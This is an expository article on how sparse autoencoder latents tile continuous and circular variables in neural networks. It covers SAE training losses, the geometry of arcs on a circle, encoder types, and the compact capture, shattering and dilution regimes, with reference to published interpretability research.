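# How groups of sparse autoencoder latents tile continuous and circular variables

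## Latents, continuous variables and what tiling means

Researchers train a sparse autoencoder (SAE) on the internal activity of a larger neural network to break that activity into parts, called latents, that a person can inspect one at a time. Some latents represent things that are either present or absent, such as Arabic script. But many quantities a network represents vary continuously, like temperature or age, or run in a cycle, like hue or the days of the week. An SAE often tiles such a quantity, meaning that it learns a group of latents that each respond to one part of the range.

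Tiling is a topic in mechanistic interpretability, which tries to reverse-engineer trained networks into variables and the procedures that operate on them. It matters for deciding what counts as a variable, because someone who reads latents one by one may find one for cold weather and another for extreme heat without noticing that the network represents temperature on a single scale.

### Activations and sparse autoencoders

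A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At every layer, it represents each token as a list of numbers called an activation, and an image model does the same for each patch of a picture. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) studied Llama-3.1-8B, an open language model. Each of its activations contains 4,096 numbers and is therefore a point in a 4,096-dimensional space.

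The individual numbers in an activation vector seldom have a clear meaning. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) describe a neuron in a small language model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Their explanation is superposition, meaning that the network represents more features than it has neurons and gives each feature its own direction across many neurons. This can work if few features are present at once. Each activation vector is then a sum of a few directions, each multiplied by a strength, and the analyst has to recover the directions and strengths from the vectors alone.

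An SAE attempts this in two steps. The encoder computes a strength for every latent:

z = ReLU(E(x − b) + c)

Here x is the activation, E is a matrix with one row per latent, b and c are learned offsets, and ReLU turns every negative number into zero. A latent fires when its entry in z is above zero. The decoder then rebuilds the activation:

x̂ = Dz + b

Column i of D is the direction that latent i adds to the reconstruction, and the full set of columns is the dictionary. Training adjusts all these numbers to make the following loss small, on average, over a very large sample of activations:

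L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σᵢ zᵢ

The squared distance ‖x − x̂‖² is the reconstruction error. The sum of the strengths is a penalty that pushes most of them to zero, and λ sets its weight. Bricken and colleagues fix the length of each decoder direction at one, since training could otherwise shrink the strengths and lengthen the directions to compensate, which would lower the penalty without changing the reconstruction.

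The penalty also reduces the strengths of the latents that should fire. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, avoid this with an encoder called TopK, which keeps the k largest strengths and sets the rest to zero. The researcher chooses k, the sparsity budget, directly, and trains the SAE on the main reconstruction error with no sparsity penalty. They used this method to train an SAE of 16 million latents on activations from GPT-4. They also use the word "latent" where Bricken and colleagues write "feature". The distinction is useful because a latent is a unit of the autoencoder, while a feature is something the network itself represents, and the two need not match one to one.

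Researchers also choose the dictionary's size, which affects the latents they find. Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries of several sizes on the same layer. With 512 latents, one responded to base64, a way of writing binary data in ordinary characters. With 4,096 latents, three did. One responded more to letters, another to digits, and the third fired on strings that decode to plain text, a distinction that surprised the team. With 16,384 latents, many more responded to base64. They called this feature splitting.

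A latent can also split without reflecting any distinction the network uses, because an SAE can lower its error just by covering the same region with more and narrower latents. Gao and colleagues mention the extreme case in a footnote. An infinitely wide SAE with k = 1 could spread latents densely through the whole space and reconstruct every activation perfectly, but it would have no structure. Good reconstruction alone is therefore weak evidence that individual latents correspond to anything the network uses.

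### From single directions to manifolds

In the decoder formula, each latent contributes along one fixed direction, and only its strength can change. According to *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?* by the interpretability company Goodfire, researchers at first hoped that each direction would represent a single concept and that the magnitude would indicate something like intensity or confidence.

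This view is known as the linear representation hypothesis. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) separate it into two claims. The first is that every representation lies along a one-dimensional line, and the second is that an activation is a sparse sum of such representations. They dispute the one-dimensional claim but keep the sparse sum. They define a feature as something that can assign several numbers to an input, so it can occupy a small subspace rather than a line.

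Under this definition alone, anyone could stack two unrelated one-dimensional features and call the result two-dimensional. Engels and colleagues therefore call a feature reducible if some rotation and shift of the axes splits it into simpler parts that are either statistically independent or never occur together. They suggest the latitude and longitude of place names as an example of the first kind, and breeds of dog as an example of the second. A circle is irreducible. Its horizontal and vertical coordinates are not independent, because knowing one leaves only two possible values for the other, and both are nonzero at most points. The irreducible features they report include circles for the days of the week, which they found by clustering SAE latents.

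Chris Olah took up the same question in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), a collection of notes that the company asks readers to treat like remarks at a lab meeting. An earlier Anthropic paper had defined a representation as linear if "features correspond to directions in activation space". Olah thought that this definition conflated how many dimensions a feature has with how features combine, and that only how they combine mattered deeply. He revised the definition so that a representation is linear if features that are present together add up, and a feature that is present more strongly is the same vector made longer.

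A multidimensional feature can satisfy both, but the scaling condition restricts its shape. If hue lies on a ring centred on the origin, a line outwards from the centre through orange contains every strength of orange, from none to intense. Distance from the centre gives the colour's strength, and angle gives its hue. Olah describes such a feature as something like an infinite, continuous collection of one-dimensional features, none of them special. An SAE has only finitely many latents, so it can assign them to only some of these lines.

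The ring is an example of a manifold, meaning here a curved, low-dimensional set of points on which the activations for one variable lie. Bhalla and colleagues concede that the word is "partly convention" and "partly hope", because nobody has shown that real activations satisfy the strict mathematical definition. Two numbers describe a manifold's size:

- The intrinsic dimension is the number of coordinates needed to say where on the manifold a point is. For a ring it is one, the angle.
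- The embedding dimension is the dimension of the smallest flat subspace that contains the manifold. For a flat ring it is two.

A manifold's intrinsic dimension can be much lower than the number of dimensions it occupies. Bhalla and colleagues found that years in Llama-3.1-8B lie along a helix, which has intrinsic dimension one but needs at least three dimensions to sit in. Colours lie on a bowl-shaped surface, with hue varying around it and lightness as another coordinate. Olah suspected that networks often bend a manifold through more dimensions than its shape requires, to keep nearby values distinguishable. If so, an analyst who keeps only the two or three dimensions that give a clean picture may lose part of the geometry.

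Bhalla and colleagues formalize the wider view by writing an activation as a sum of points, one from each of the few manifolds active for that input. If every manifold is a straight ray, the formula reduces to the older picture of single directions. They offer it as a model they can reason about exactly and don't claim that it holds for networks.

### A circle covered by arcs

Suppose that the activations for hue lie on a circle of radius one around the offset b, and write θ for the angle of a given hue. A latent whose encoder row points at the angle θᵢ then has the strength

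zᵢ = ReLU(a cos(θ − θᵢ) − t)

where a is the length of the row within the plane of the circle and t is a threshold. If t lies between zero and a, the latent is silent around most of the circle and fires only on an arc centred on θᵢ. Now place eight such latents 45° apart and set t to about 0.71a. Each one fires on an arc of 90°. The arcs overlap, so that almost every hue activates exactly two neighbours, and the balance between the two shows where between their centres the hue falls. Together the eight latents cover the circle, though none of them responds to hue as a whole.

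This is the simplest form of tiling, which Bhalla and colleagues define as localized latents with overlapping ranges whose joint activity encodes position along the manifold. A latent's receptive field is the range of values on which it fires, here an arc of 90°. Its tuning curve is a plot of its average strength against the value of the variable, here a single bump shaped like the top of a cosine wave. Latents in trained SAEs are less regular. On the temperature manifold in Llama-3.1-8B, Goodfire shows a latent labelled "Cold weather and its effects" firing at one end and a latent for extreme heat firing at the other. For the days of the week, Bhalla and colleagues sampled points in the space around the activations, ran them through several SAEs and coloured each point by its strongest latent. The space divided into regions selective for single days, with borders that differed between types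 of SAE.

Two other arrangements can look like tiling. One is a set of unrelated categories. A dictionary might hold a latent for each breed of dog, and these would also fire on separate inputs and together cover the topic. But the breeds have no order along a curve, whereas in a tiled variable such as color, the latent for orange overlaps with those for red and yellow but not with the one for blue. The difference is hard to see when there are few values. Seven latents that each fire on one weekday have the same tuning curves whether the network represents the week as a ring or as seven separate items. Olah proposed looking at the space between the values. If a network places midnight on Tuesday between Tuesday and Wednesday, that is some evidence of a continuous representation. *Spokes, not a Ring* (2026) reports that weekdays in natural text do not systematically fill the gaps, which is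 a reason for caution here.

The other arrangement is one latent whose activation grows with the quantity, like the column in a thermometer. Its tuning curve is a slope without a peak, and a single direction represents the whole range. Chris Olah and Josh Batson drew this contrast for vision models in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates — May 2023*. A network could represent the orientation of a curve with one neuron whose activation gives the angle, or with a pair that gives its sine and cosine. Earlier research had instead found about ten neurons, each responding to curves in its own range of orientations. Neuroscientists call the thermometer scheme variable coding and the scheme with many ranges value coding. If a single latent represents a cyclic quantity in the thermometer scheme, its activation must jump from the top of its scale to the bottom somewhere, even though the values on either side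 of the jump are neighbours.

### Earlier forms of the idea

Neuroscientists were describing cells in these terms long before anyone trained an SAE. Butts and Goldman (2006), in *Tuning Curves, Neuronal Variability, and Sensory Coding*, define the tuning curve as a plot of a neuron's average firing rate against some property of the stimulus, and give the orientation-selective cells of the visual cortex as a standard example. Their smallest example is the cricket's four wind-sensitive neurons, whose tuning curves are cut-off cosines with peaks 90° apart, so together they cover every wind direction. *Neuroscience-inspired online unsupervised learning algorithms* (2019) uses the phrase "manifold-tiling" and gives cut-off cosines as the best receptive fields for a circle under a brain-inspired learning objective, in the limit of very many units.

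Butts and Goldman also warn against naming a neuron after its peak. For a typical bell-shaped tuning curve with little noise, they calculated that the neuron carried the most information about stimuli 37° to either side of the peak, near the steepest part of the curve. At four times the noise, the peak became the most informative point. A label based on the examples that activate a latent most strongly may likewise leave out what the latent contributes on the sides of its tuning curve.

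The best-known biological case is the place cell. Burgess (2014), in *The 2014 Nobel Prize in Physiology or Medicine*, recounts how John O'Keefe and John Dostrovsky recorded from the hippocampus of rats and found that 8 of 76 cells responded to the animal's location. Later work showed that each such cell fires only in one small part of the environment, and that recording enough of them at once reveals where the rat is. Head-direction cells are a closer match for a ring. Each fires when the rat faces a particular direction, regardless of its location, and the preferred directions of all the cells rotate together.

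Unlike place cells, which are part of the rat's brain, and curve-detecting neurons, which are part of the vision model, SAE latents belong to a separate model that researchers fitted afterwards. The network under study does not use them. Tiles in an SAE may therefore reflect how the network divides a variable, or only how the SAE approximates a curve that the network does not divide.

Olah and Batson's note of May 2023 was an early attempt to see whether a network would divide such a variable by itself. They trained a toy network on a large number of input features spaced evenly around a circle. For each example they drew a random angle θ and a magnitude m, and the feature at angle φ took the value

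m cos((φ − θ)/ℓ) if |φ − θ| ≤ πℓ/2, and zero otherwise.

The length scale ℓ sets how wide an arc of features switches on together, and so how finely the network has to tell positions apart. When Olah and Batson varied ℓ, they saw what they call "emergent discretization", in which a continuous ring changes into discrete units. They speculated that this might be what people mean by "features". Anthropic presents the results as extremely preliminary, and Olah and Batson add that the pattern at the smallest length scale may be a failure of training.

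Five months later, Bricken and colleagues connected the idea to SAEs. They had conjectured that feature splitting reflects an ideal, finite set of true features, which larger dictionaries approximate more closely. But they also raised the possibility of "feature manifolds", some of which could not be described uniquely by any finite list of one-dimensional features. They wrote that this might explain why features kept splitting as their dictionaries grew. If they are right, there may be no correct number of latents for such a variable.

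## Why a sparsity penalty splits a circle into arcs

An SAE can lower its loss by tiling a circle even if no point on the circle has a special role in the network. For the same hue circle of radius one, with activations spread evenly and no other feature present, four latents are enough to reconstruct every point exactly. But the loss is lower with eight latents and lower still with twenty-four, because latents whose directions are closer to a point can reconstruct it with less total activation.

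### Strengths cannot be negative

Two coordinates can describe any point in a plane only because they can be negative. A ReLU latent's activation can't be negative, so an SAE needs two latents with opposite decoder directions, v and −v, to represent both halves of a single axis. A proof in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses this pair, with one latent for positive values and one for negative.

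In a plane, two latents can reach only the wedge between their directions, so covering every direction around the centre takes at least three, for example at 120° to each other. Two would be enough if the SAE's offset b were outside the circle, since a single wedge starting at b can contain the whole circle. But the latents would then have to span the distance from b to every point, and their strengths would add up to at least 2 on average, which is more than for any arrangement discussed below.

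If only three or four latents surround the circle, two of them have to fire together to reconstruct each point, except the few that lie exactly on a decoder direction.

Engels and colleagues argue for tiling by considering a dictionary with just two directions spanning the plane of an irreducible feature. Both must be active to reconstruct the feature, since it would otherwise be reducible. The sparsity penalty discourages them from firing together, so Engels and colleagues expect the dictionary to learn many directions in the same plane instead. They make the argument in words and don't calculate how much the extra directions reduce the penalty, or whether adding more eventually stops reducing it.

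### What finer tiles save

The following calculation uses only plane geometry and does not come from a published paper. Place n decoder directions of length one at equal distances around the circle, and suppose first that only one latent may fire for each point. If the nearest direction is at an angle φ from the point, the best strength is cos φ, which leaves a squared error of sin²φ. The angle φ is never more than π/n, and averaging over the circle gives

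mean squared error = 1/2 − (n/4π) sin(2π/n)

Now let the two nearest latents fire. They can reconstruct the point exactly. If the point is at an angle ψ from the midpoint between them, their strengths add up to cos ψ / cos(π/n), and the average is

mean total strength = (n/π) tan(π/n)

This total is at least one, because unit vectors whose strengths sum to s add up to a vector of length at most s.

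| Latents | Mean squared error, one active | Mean total strength, two active | Lowest mean loss at λ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.293 | 1.654 | 0.156 |
| 4 | 0.182 | 1.273 | 0.122 |
| 8 | 0.050 | 1.055 | 0.103 |
| 24 | 0.006 | 1.006 | 0.098 |
| no limit | 0 | 1 | 0.0975 |

The last column gives the smallest training loss L that any encoder could reach with these directions. At that minimum the strengths are slightly too small for exact reconstruction, because shrinking them by that amount lowers the penalty more than it raises the reconstruction error.

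For large n, the error with one active latent and the excess strength with two both shrink like π²/(3n²), so doubling the number of latents cuts each to about a quarter. Finer tiles always lower the loss, but by less and less. Going from four latents to eight lowers it by 0.020, going from eight to twenty-four lowers it by less than 0.005, and adding any more could lower it by at most another 0.0005.

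The incentive is stronger if the penalty counts active latents, as Engels and colleagues write it, instead of adding up their strengths. Two active latents then add 2λ to the loss however close together they are, while one adds λ plus an error that vanishes as the tiles get smaller. Tiling can therefore reduce the penalty by up to half, compared with about a fifth when the penalty is on total strength and the starting point is four latents.

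This calculation doesn't determine where the tiles go, because rotating all the directions by the same angle leaves every number in the table unchanged. If an SAE trained on such a circle puts the border between two latents at a particular hue, that position is due to chance in training, not a division in the data.

### The same incentive in more dimensions

A penalty on strengths penalizes each latent separately, so a point between two perpendicular directions gets a larger penalty than a point of the same length on one of them. This effect grows with dimension. On a circle, four latents at right angles need an average total strength of 1.27. On a sphere in eight dimensions, one positive and one negative latent per axis need an average of 2.33. The lower limit is one in both cases, so the penalty can fall much further in eight dimensions.

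Dalili and Mahdavi (2026), in *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability*, prove that the incentive exists in any number of dimensions above one. They consider a feature whose activations are uniform on a sphere of radius t in a d-dimensional subspace. Their starting dictionary has d perpendicular directions, which are enough to represent every activation because strengths can be negative. For each activation, they choose the strengths that minimize half the squared error plus λ times the sum of the absolute strengths.

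Each direction then handles one coordinate, and the penalty makes each strength smaller than its coordinate by λ. If a coordinate is 0.6, for instance, the best strength is 0.6 − λ. When all the coordinates are larger than λ in absolute value, the reconstruction falls short by λ along every direction at once. Now add another direction of length one in the same subspace, with coordinates c₁ to c_d. For activations whose coordinates have the same signs, its dot product with the missing part is

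λ(|c₁| + … + |c_d|)

This is greater than λ unless the new direction coincides with an old one or its opposite. Giving the new latent a small strength therefore lowers the error term faster than it raises the penalty, so the average loss falls even though the original directions already spanned the whole subspace. The proof requires λ to be below t/√d so that enough activations have all their coordinates above λ.

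Dalili and Mahdavi also give a loose lower bound on the drop in loss. For a diagonal direction on the unit circle with λ = 0.1, the bound is about 0.0002, while the actual drop, calculated with the same geometry as in the table, is about 0.009. Their result on duplicates is more relevant to training. If a dictionary contains the d perpendicular directions and some copies of them, turning one copy by an arbitrarily small angle lowers the loss. Gradual improvement therefore does not have to stop at a compact dictionary with spare latents.

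The theorem applies to the best possible strengths for each activation. A trained SAE has to compute its strengths with an encoder, and the encoder cannot always produce them. (Dalili and Mahdavi's own remedy is to charge for whole subspaces instead of single directions.)

### What a one-layer encoder can produce

Return to the circle and write δ for the angle between neighbouring directions. For exact reconstruction with two active latents, a latent's strength at an angle φ from its centre should be

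sin(δ − |φ|) / sin δ

up to |φ| = δ, and zero beyond. With more than four latents, this tuning curve rises to a sharp point. A ReLU latent instead has the rounded tuning curve ReLU(a cos φ − t). The reason for the mismatch is that the ideal strength follows one linear formula when the latent fires with its left neighbour and another when it fires with its right neighbour. The encoder has only one row of weights for each latent.

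Four latents at right angles are an exception, because their ideal tuning curve is exactly a cosine cut off at zero. With eight latents and the 90° arcs described in the previous section, the best choice of a is about 2.73, and the mean squared error is 0.009. The reconstructed curve is no longer quite a circle, with a radius of 0.80 at the centre of each latent's arc and 1.09 halfway between two centres. If a is adjusted for a penalty of λ = 0.1, the mean loss is about 0.112, which is still below the 0.122 for four latents but above the 0.103 that ideal strengths would give.

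A ReLU encoder could avoid the error by setting the threshold t to zero. Any even number n ≥ 4 of equally spaced latents then reconstructs the circle exactly if a = 4/n. But each latent fires on half the circle, and the mean total strength stays at 4/π, about 1.273, regardless of the number of latents. Additional latents help only if the threshold is positive, which narrows the arcs and brings back some error.

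These figures illustrate a general limit called the amortisation gap. Mencattini, Nikolaou and colleagues (2026), in *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts*, explain that finding the best sparse code requires a separate optimization for every activation, and that an SAE loses accuracy by replacing this with one pass through its encoder. O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt (2024), in *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders*, prove that an encoder with one linear step and one nonlinearity cannot close this gap in general when two or more features can be active and there are more features than dimensions. In their example, three features lie in a plane and at most two are active. The encoder computes its values before the nonlinearity from a two-dimensional point, so they have too little freedom to recover every valid combination. *AbsTopK* (2025)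 describes the SAE encoder as a single step of an iterative method for finding sparse codes, where more steps would give more accurate codes but require more computation.

### Experiments on circles and spheres

Trained SAEs do tile circles. In *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025) trained ReLU SAEs with a penalty on total strength to reconstruct points on the unit circle. With 4, 8 and 24 latents, the decoder directions spread around the circle and each latent fired on its own arc. Finer tiling lowered the total loss slightly, and the loss levelled off only after dozens of latents. This agrees with the calculation above, in which most of the saving comes from the first few latents.

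Michaud and colleagues repeated the experiment with λ = 0.1 on hyperspheres, the equivalents of a sphere's surface in other dimensions. On the higher-dimensional ones, the loss kept falling up to at least 10,000 latents. For dimensions 6 to 8, it fell roughly as n^(−0.05) between 100 and 10,000 latents, where n is the number of latents. At that rate, a hundredfold increase in latents lowers the loss by only about a fifth. They worry that even such small gains could lead an SAE to tile common features at the expense of rarer ones.

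In all these experiments, every point was the same distance from the centre. When Michaud and colleagues let the distance vary between 0.5 and 2, which turns the circle into a thick ring, the SAEs no longer tiled it. Their loss stopped improving at around 2d latents, where d is the dimension of the subspace, or about four latents for a plane. The researchers think the SAEs probably learned a positive and a negative latent for each axis. They found the same plateau with JumpReLU, which sets every value below a threshold to zero and leaves the rest unchanged.

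They consider the thick ring more realistic because a feature can vary in strength, as in Olah's picture of hue and intensity. If they are right, we should expect less tiling in a real network than on the circle of fixed radius.

The encoder's formula suggests why the ring resists tiling, although Michaud and colleagues did not test this explanation. For a point at distance r from the centre, a latent fires when

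cos φ > t/(ar)

so the width of its arc depends on r. A latent that covers 90° at r = 1 covers 139° at r = 2 and never fires at r = 0.5. Only a threshold of zero gives the same arc at every distance, and with a zero threshold the total strength does not fall as latents are added beyond four. That would explain a plateau at four. Ideal strengths, by contrast, would simply grow in proportion to r, and finer tiles would continue to save as much as before. On this account the obstacle is the encoder and not the loss.

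If r varied only between 0.9 and 1.1, the same formula would give the latent an arc between 76° and 100° wide, which is still recognizably a tile. The experiment varied r fourfold. Whether a ReLU SAE tiles a real variable may therefore depend on how much the variable's strength changes from one input to the next.

Dot products show the same weakness on separate clusters. In *Projecting Assumptions*, Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on clusters of points in a plane, some near the origin and some further out. They scored how well single latents picked out each cluster using F1, which is 1 if a latent fires on all of a cluster's points and nothing else. ReLU and JumpReLU latents scored 1 on a cluster that a straight line could separate from the others, but never above 0.5 on a cluster closer to the origin that no straight line could separate. Hindupur and colleagues also built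 an SAE called SpaDE, whose encoder measures the distance from an activation to learned points instead of taking dot products. SpaDE's best latents scored 1 on both clusters.

### How different encoders divide the space

A ReLU latent fires on a half-space, meaning everything on one side of a flat boundary, so on a circle it fires on an arc. A JumpReLU latent also fires on a half-space, but its strength jumps at the boundary instead of rising from zero. It can therefore exactly produce the best code with one active latent. If its threshold is cos(π/n), it fires only on the points closer to its direction than to any other latent's, with strength cos φ. A ReLU latent cannot match this because it subtracts the threshold from the strength. According to *AbsTopK*, ReLU corresponds to a penalty on the sum of the strengths, and JumpReLU to a penalty on the number of active latents.

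Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, point out that a TopK latent's region, unlike a ReLU latent's, depends on the competing latents. It need not be convex and can consist of several pieces. Hindupur and colleagues show that if the encoder has no bias apart from the common offset b, every region is a union of infinite pyramids with their tips at b, so moving a point straight away from b never changes which latents fire.

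Bhalla and colleagues found that TopK latents divided the space around the weekday activations in Llama-3.1-8B by angle, while the latents of an SAE with a penalty on total strength divided it along straight boundaries. So in principle, a TopK SAE could tile a thick ring as finely as a thin circle. Michaud and colleagues trained only ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs on the ring, so the plateau they found may not occur with TopK.

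The saving in total strength cannot explain tiling by a TopK SAE, since its loss has no penalty. A tight budget can. Dalili and Mahdavi prove that if k is smaller than d, the number of directions needed to keep the error below ε grows at least as fast as

(t/ε)^((d − k)/k)

On a circle with k = 1, this means halving the largest error takes about twice as many latents. In eight dimensions with k = 1, it takes at least about 128 times as many. If strengths can be negative, d perpendicular directions are enough once k reaches d, so tiling is no longer necessary.

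Dalili and Mahdavi varied the number of latents a TopK SAE could activate at once, using synthetic activations that each summed four features from a set of 256. With 64 active latents allowed, the SAE used about two latents per feature dimension, such as 8 for a four-dimensional feature and 32 for a sixteen-dimensional one. They then halved the limit to 32, an average of eight active latents for each feature present. The four-dimensional features still used about 8 latents each, but the sixteen-dimensional ones now used 647, and their explained variance fell from 93% to 47%.

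However, SAEs can tile even with a sufficient budget. In another experiment, Dalili and Mahdavi trained dictionaries of 256 latents on a synthetic circle, sphere and helix. Their TopK SAEs could use four latents at a time, more than the circle requires, but still assigned latents to small local regions. The loss neither favors nor penalizes this arrangement. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* proves that even for activations along a single line, infinitely many TopK SAEs with k of at least two have zero error, and some of them use almost perpendicular sets of decoder directions.

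Which of the equally good dictionaries an SAE learns then depends on training and on the number of latents. If many directions already surround a circle, keeping the four largest dot products selects the four nearest directions, so every latent is local even without a sparsity penalty. The second experiment had 256 latents to represent one simple shape, while the first had 4,096 latents for 256 features, or 16 per feature. This difference may be why one SAE tiled and the other mostly used two latents per dimension, but no experiment has varied the number of spare latents separately.

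## Three ways a dictionary can represent a curve

Bhalla and colleagues wanted to classify the dictionaries that SAEs learn for curved variables and find out which kind occurs in a language model. They model an activation as a sum of points on manifolds. The SAE's decoder also adds up contributions from its latents, so one group of latents can in principle rebuild the point on one manifold while other latents rebuild the rest of the activation.

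A dictionary that stores points and reconstructs each activation as a weighted average of them cannot do this. Suppose two circles are always present together. Each stored point has to lie near whole activations, so it represents a pair of positions, one on each circle. To mark eight positions on each circle, the dictionary needs 64 points, whereas 16 directions would be enough. Bhalla and colleagues prove a general result for two manifolds in perpendicular subspaces. If the second manifold stays at least δ from the origin and each stored point lies within ε of the data, every stored point is at least δ − ε away from the first manifold. They therefore limit their analysis to SAEs that store directions.

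### Capture, shattering and dilution

In compact capture, a small fixed group of latents spans the manifold and fires together on all of it. Goodfire compares this group to a coordinate system, though not the most natural one, because its axes are straight and the manifold is curved.

In shattering, each latent fires on its own region of the manifold, and distant regions share almost no latents. The number of latents then depends on the manifold's size, not on its embedding dimension.

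Dilution lies between the two. Several latents fire at each point, and the set changes gradually along the manifold. Bhalla and colleagues write that the total number of latents is often about ten times the embedding dimension, because several latents cover every region. They regard both shattering and dilution as tiling, by single latents in shattering and by groups in dilution.

Their appendix turns these descriptions into a test. For each pair of latents in a group, they estimate a coupling from the firing patterns. It is positive if the two tend to fire together after accounting for all other latents, and negative if they tend to exclude each other. The average sign of these couplings, ρ, lies between −1 and +1. With d for the embedding dimension and a threshold τ that the analyst chooses, the test is:

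| Regime | Latents in the group | Average sign of couplings |
|---|---|---|
| Compact capture | about d | ρ ≥ τ |
| Shattering | many more than d | ρ ≤ −τ |
| Dilution | many more than d | −τ < ρ < τ |

The choice of τ can decide how a group is classified. The eight latents with 90° arcs from the hue example form 28 pairs, of which 8 are neighbours. If neighbours have positive couplings and all other pairs have negative ones, ρ is (8 − 20)/28, or about −0.43. The group counts as shattered at τ = 0.4 and as diluted at τ = 0.5.

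Four latents at right angles reconstruct a centred circle exactly, but this arrangement fits none of the three rows. The SAEs of Michaud and colleagues probably learned it on the thick ring. Opposite latents never fire together, so two of the six pairs have negative couplings and ρ cannot exceed 1/3. The group therefore fails the test for capture at any higher threshold, although four latents are hardly "many more" than two.

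### What the recovery theorem assumes

Bhalla and colleagues also prove that an SAE captures a manifold compactly under four conditions:

- After subtraction of a fixed offset, the manifold lies in a flat subspace of dimension d.
- Some set S* of d latents in the dictionary spans exactly this subspace.
- The dictionary is incoherent, meaning that the largest absolute dot product μ between any two decoder directions is below 1/(2d − 1). (The paper writes k for d.)
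- The SAE reconstructs every point on the manifold with an error of at most λ, which in this theorem is a bound on the error and not the weight of a penalty.

Then the d latents in S* are enough by themselves. For every point x on the manifold, measured from the offset,

‖x − Σ zᵢDᵢ‖ = O(λ), summed over the latents i in S*

so the error is at most a constant times λ. The constant contains the factor 1/(1 − (2d − 1)μ), which makes the guarantee weaker as μ approaches its limit.

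The proof compares the SAE's code for a point with an exact code that uses only the latents in S*. Both decode to nearly the same vector, so in an incoherent dictionary the SAE's code must put very little strength on latents outside S*. Dropping those latents therefore adds little error.

The theorem excludes tiled dictionaries by assumption, through its incoherence condition. For a circle, d is 2 and μ must be below 1/3, so any two decoder directions must be at least 70° apart. Neighbouring latents in the hue example are 45° apart and have a dot product of 0.71. The condition also rules out a third latent in the circle's plane, because among any three directions in a plane, two have an absolute dot product of at least 0.5. The same holds in higher dimensions, where any d + 1 directions in a d-dimensional space include a pair with an absolute dot product of at least 1/d. The theorem shows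 that an SAE with exactly one latent per dimension will use those latents, but it gives no reason to expect training to produce such a dictionary.

The exact code in the proof can also contain negative strengths, which ordinary SAEs do not allow. Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *Structuring Sparsity*, point out that a ReLU restricts a group of latents to a cone. For two latents in a plane, this cone is the wedge between their directions. The incoherence condition rules out adding the opposite directions, so two ReLU latents could capture a circle in the theorem's sense only if it lay inside the wedge, to one side of the origin.

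Finally, the proof replaces the SAE's encoder with orthogonal matching pursuit. This algorithm picks the latent that best matches the activation, recalculates the strengths of the chosen latents, and repeats this on whatever remains unexplained. The replacement matters when the SAE can use more than d latents. Under the incoherence condition, any other exact code for a point on the manifold needs more than d latents, so such an SAE might find one and reconstruct the point perfectly without using S* in the way the theorem describes.

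Even if the decoder contains a suitable group of latents, a trained encoder may activate others and miss the compact code. This can happen because of the amortisation gap, which O'Neill and colleagues proved exists even in cases where a better algorithm could recover the sparse code exactly.

But a better encoder may not help if the dictionary is wrong. Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, tested this on synthetic activations with known concepts. They kept the decoders of trained SAEs and replaced the encoders with an optimization for each activation, which barely improved recovery of the concepts. With the true dictionary, the same optimization recovered the concepts nearly perfectly at every size from 50 to 10,000 concepts. The SAEs' learned decoder directions were substantially wrong. Each concept was a single direction, so the experiment doesn't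 measure how well SAEs learn directions for a curve. It does suggest that the theorem's second condition, a dictionary with the right span, is at least as hard to meet as the condition on the encoder.

### A benchmark with known manifolds

To see which regime appears in practice, Bhalla and colleagues built synthetic activations from eight types of manifold: circles, spheres, tori, Möbius strips, Swiss rolls, helices, flat disks and line segments. They made six variants of each, such as circles of different radii, and placed the 48 instances at random orientations in a 128-dimensional space. They centred every instance and scaled it to the same average size, since a large Swiss roll would otherwise take up most of the SAE's capacity. Each test activation was the sum of four points, each from a different instance, with almost no noise.

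They then trained TopK SAEs with 512 latents on two million samples, using nine values of k from 3 to 25. This dictionary has room for compact representations. The embedding dimensions of the 48 instances add up to 126, so one positive and one negative latent per dimension would take 252 latents, about half the dictionary.

Their main measure is the restricted R², the share of a manifold's variance that the SAE explains with only n of its latents. They choose these latents greedily, at each step taking the decoder direction that explains the most remaining variance in the manifold's true contribution and subtracting what it explains. They then keep the SAE's activations for the chosen latents, set all others to zero and decode. A score near 1 with n equal to the embedding dimension indicates compact capture.

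It matters that the measure uses the SAE's own activation strengths. When 24 latents tile a circle, each fires on only a small arc, so two of them would explain roughly a tenth of the variance. But almost any two of their directions span the plane, so the pair would pass a test for capturing the circle that used directions alone.

Capture was best at a budget near k = 4. As k rose, the SAEs moved from shattering to capture to dilution. The paper describes this as the effect of "increasing sparsity", by which it means increasing k. A larger k lets more latents fire and makes the code less sparse, so reading the phrase in its usual sense would reverse the order of the three regimes.

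A peak at k = 4 can't mean that the SAE fully captures every manifold. With four instances present, the SAE can activate only one latent per instance on average, while the instances' embedding dimensions add up to 10.5 on average. Even with four directions around a circle, allowing only one to fire leaves 18% of the variance unexplained. The pairwise couplings suggest a higher optimum, since they separated the manifolds into clean groups when k was about 8 to 16, a range that includes 10.5.

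Shattering at the smallest budgets agrees with Dalili and Mahdavi's proof that a tight budget requires many more directions. The proof does not explain dilution at large budgets, which probably happens because the TopK loss does not favour a small group of latents over a large, redundant one. An experiment in *A Deeper Analysis of Block-Sparse Featurizers* (Jerpelea and Ananthram, 2026) fits this explanation. It used a dictionary whose units are three-dimensional subspaces, so one unit can hold a whole circle or helix. With four manifolds present, single units recovered many of them when four units were allowed, but every manifold was split across several units when eight were allowed.

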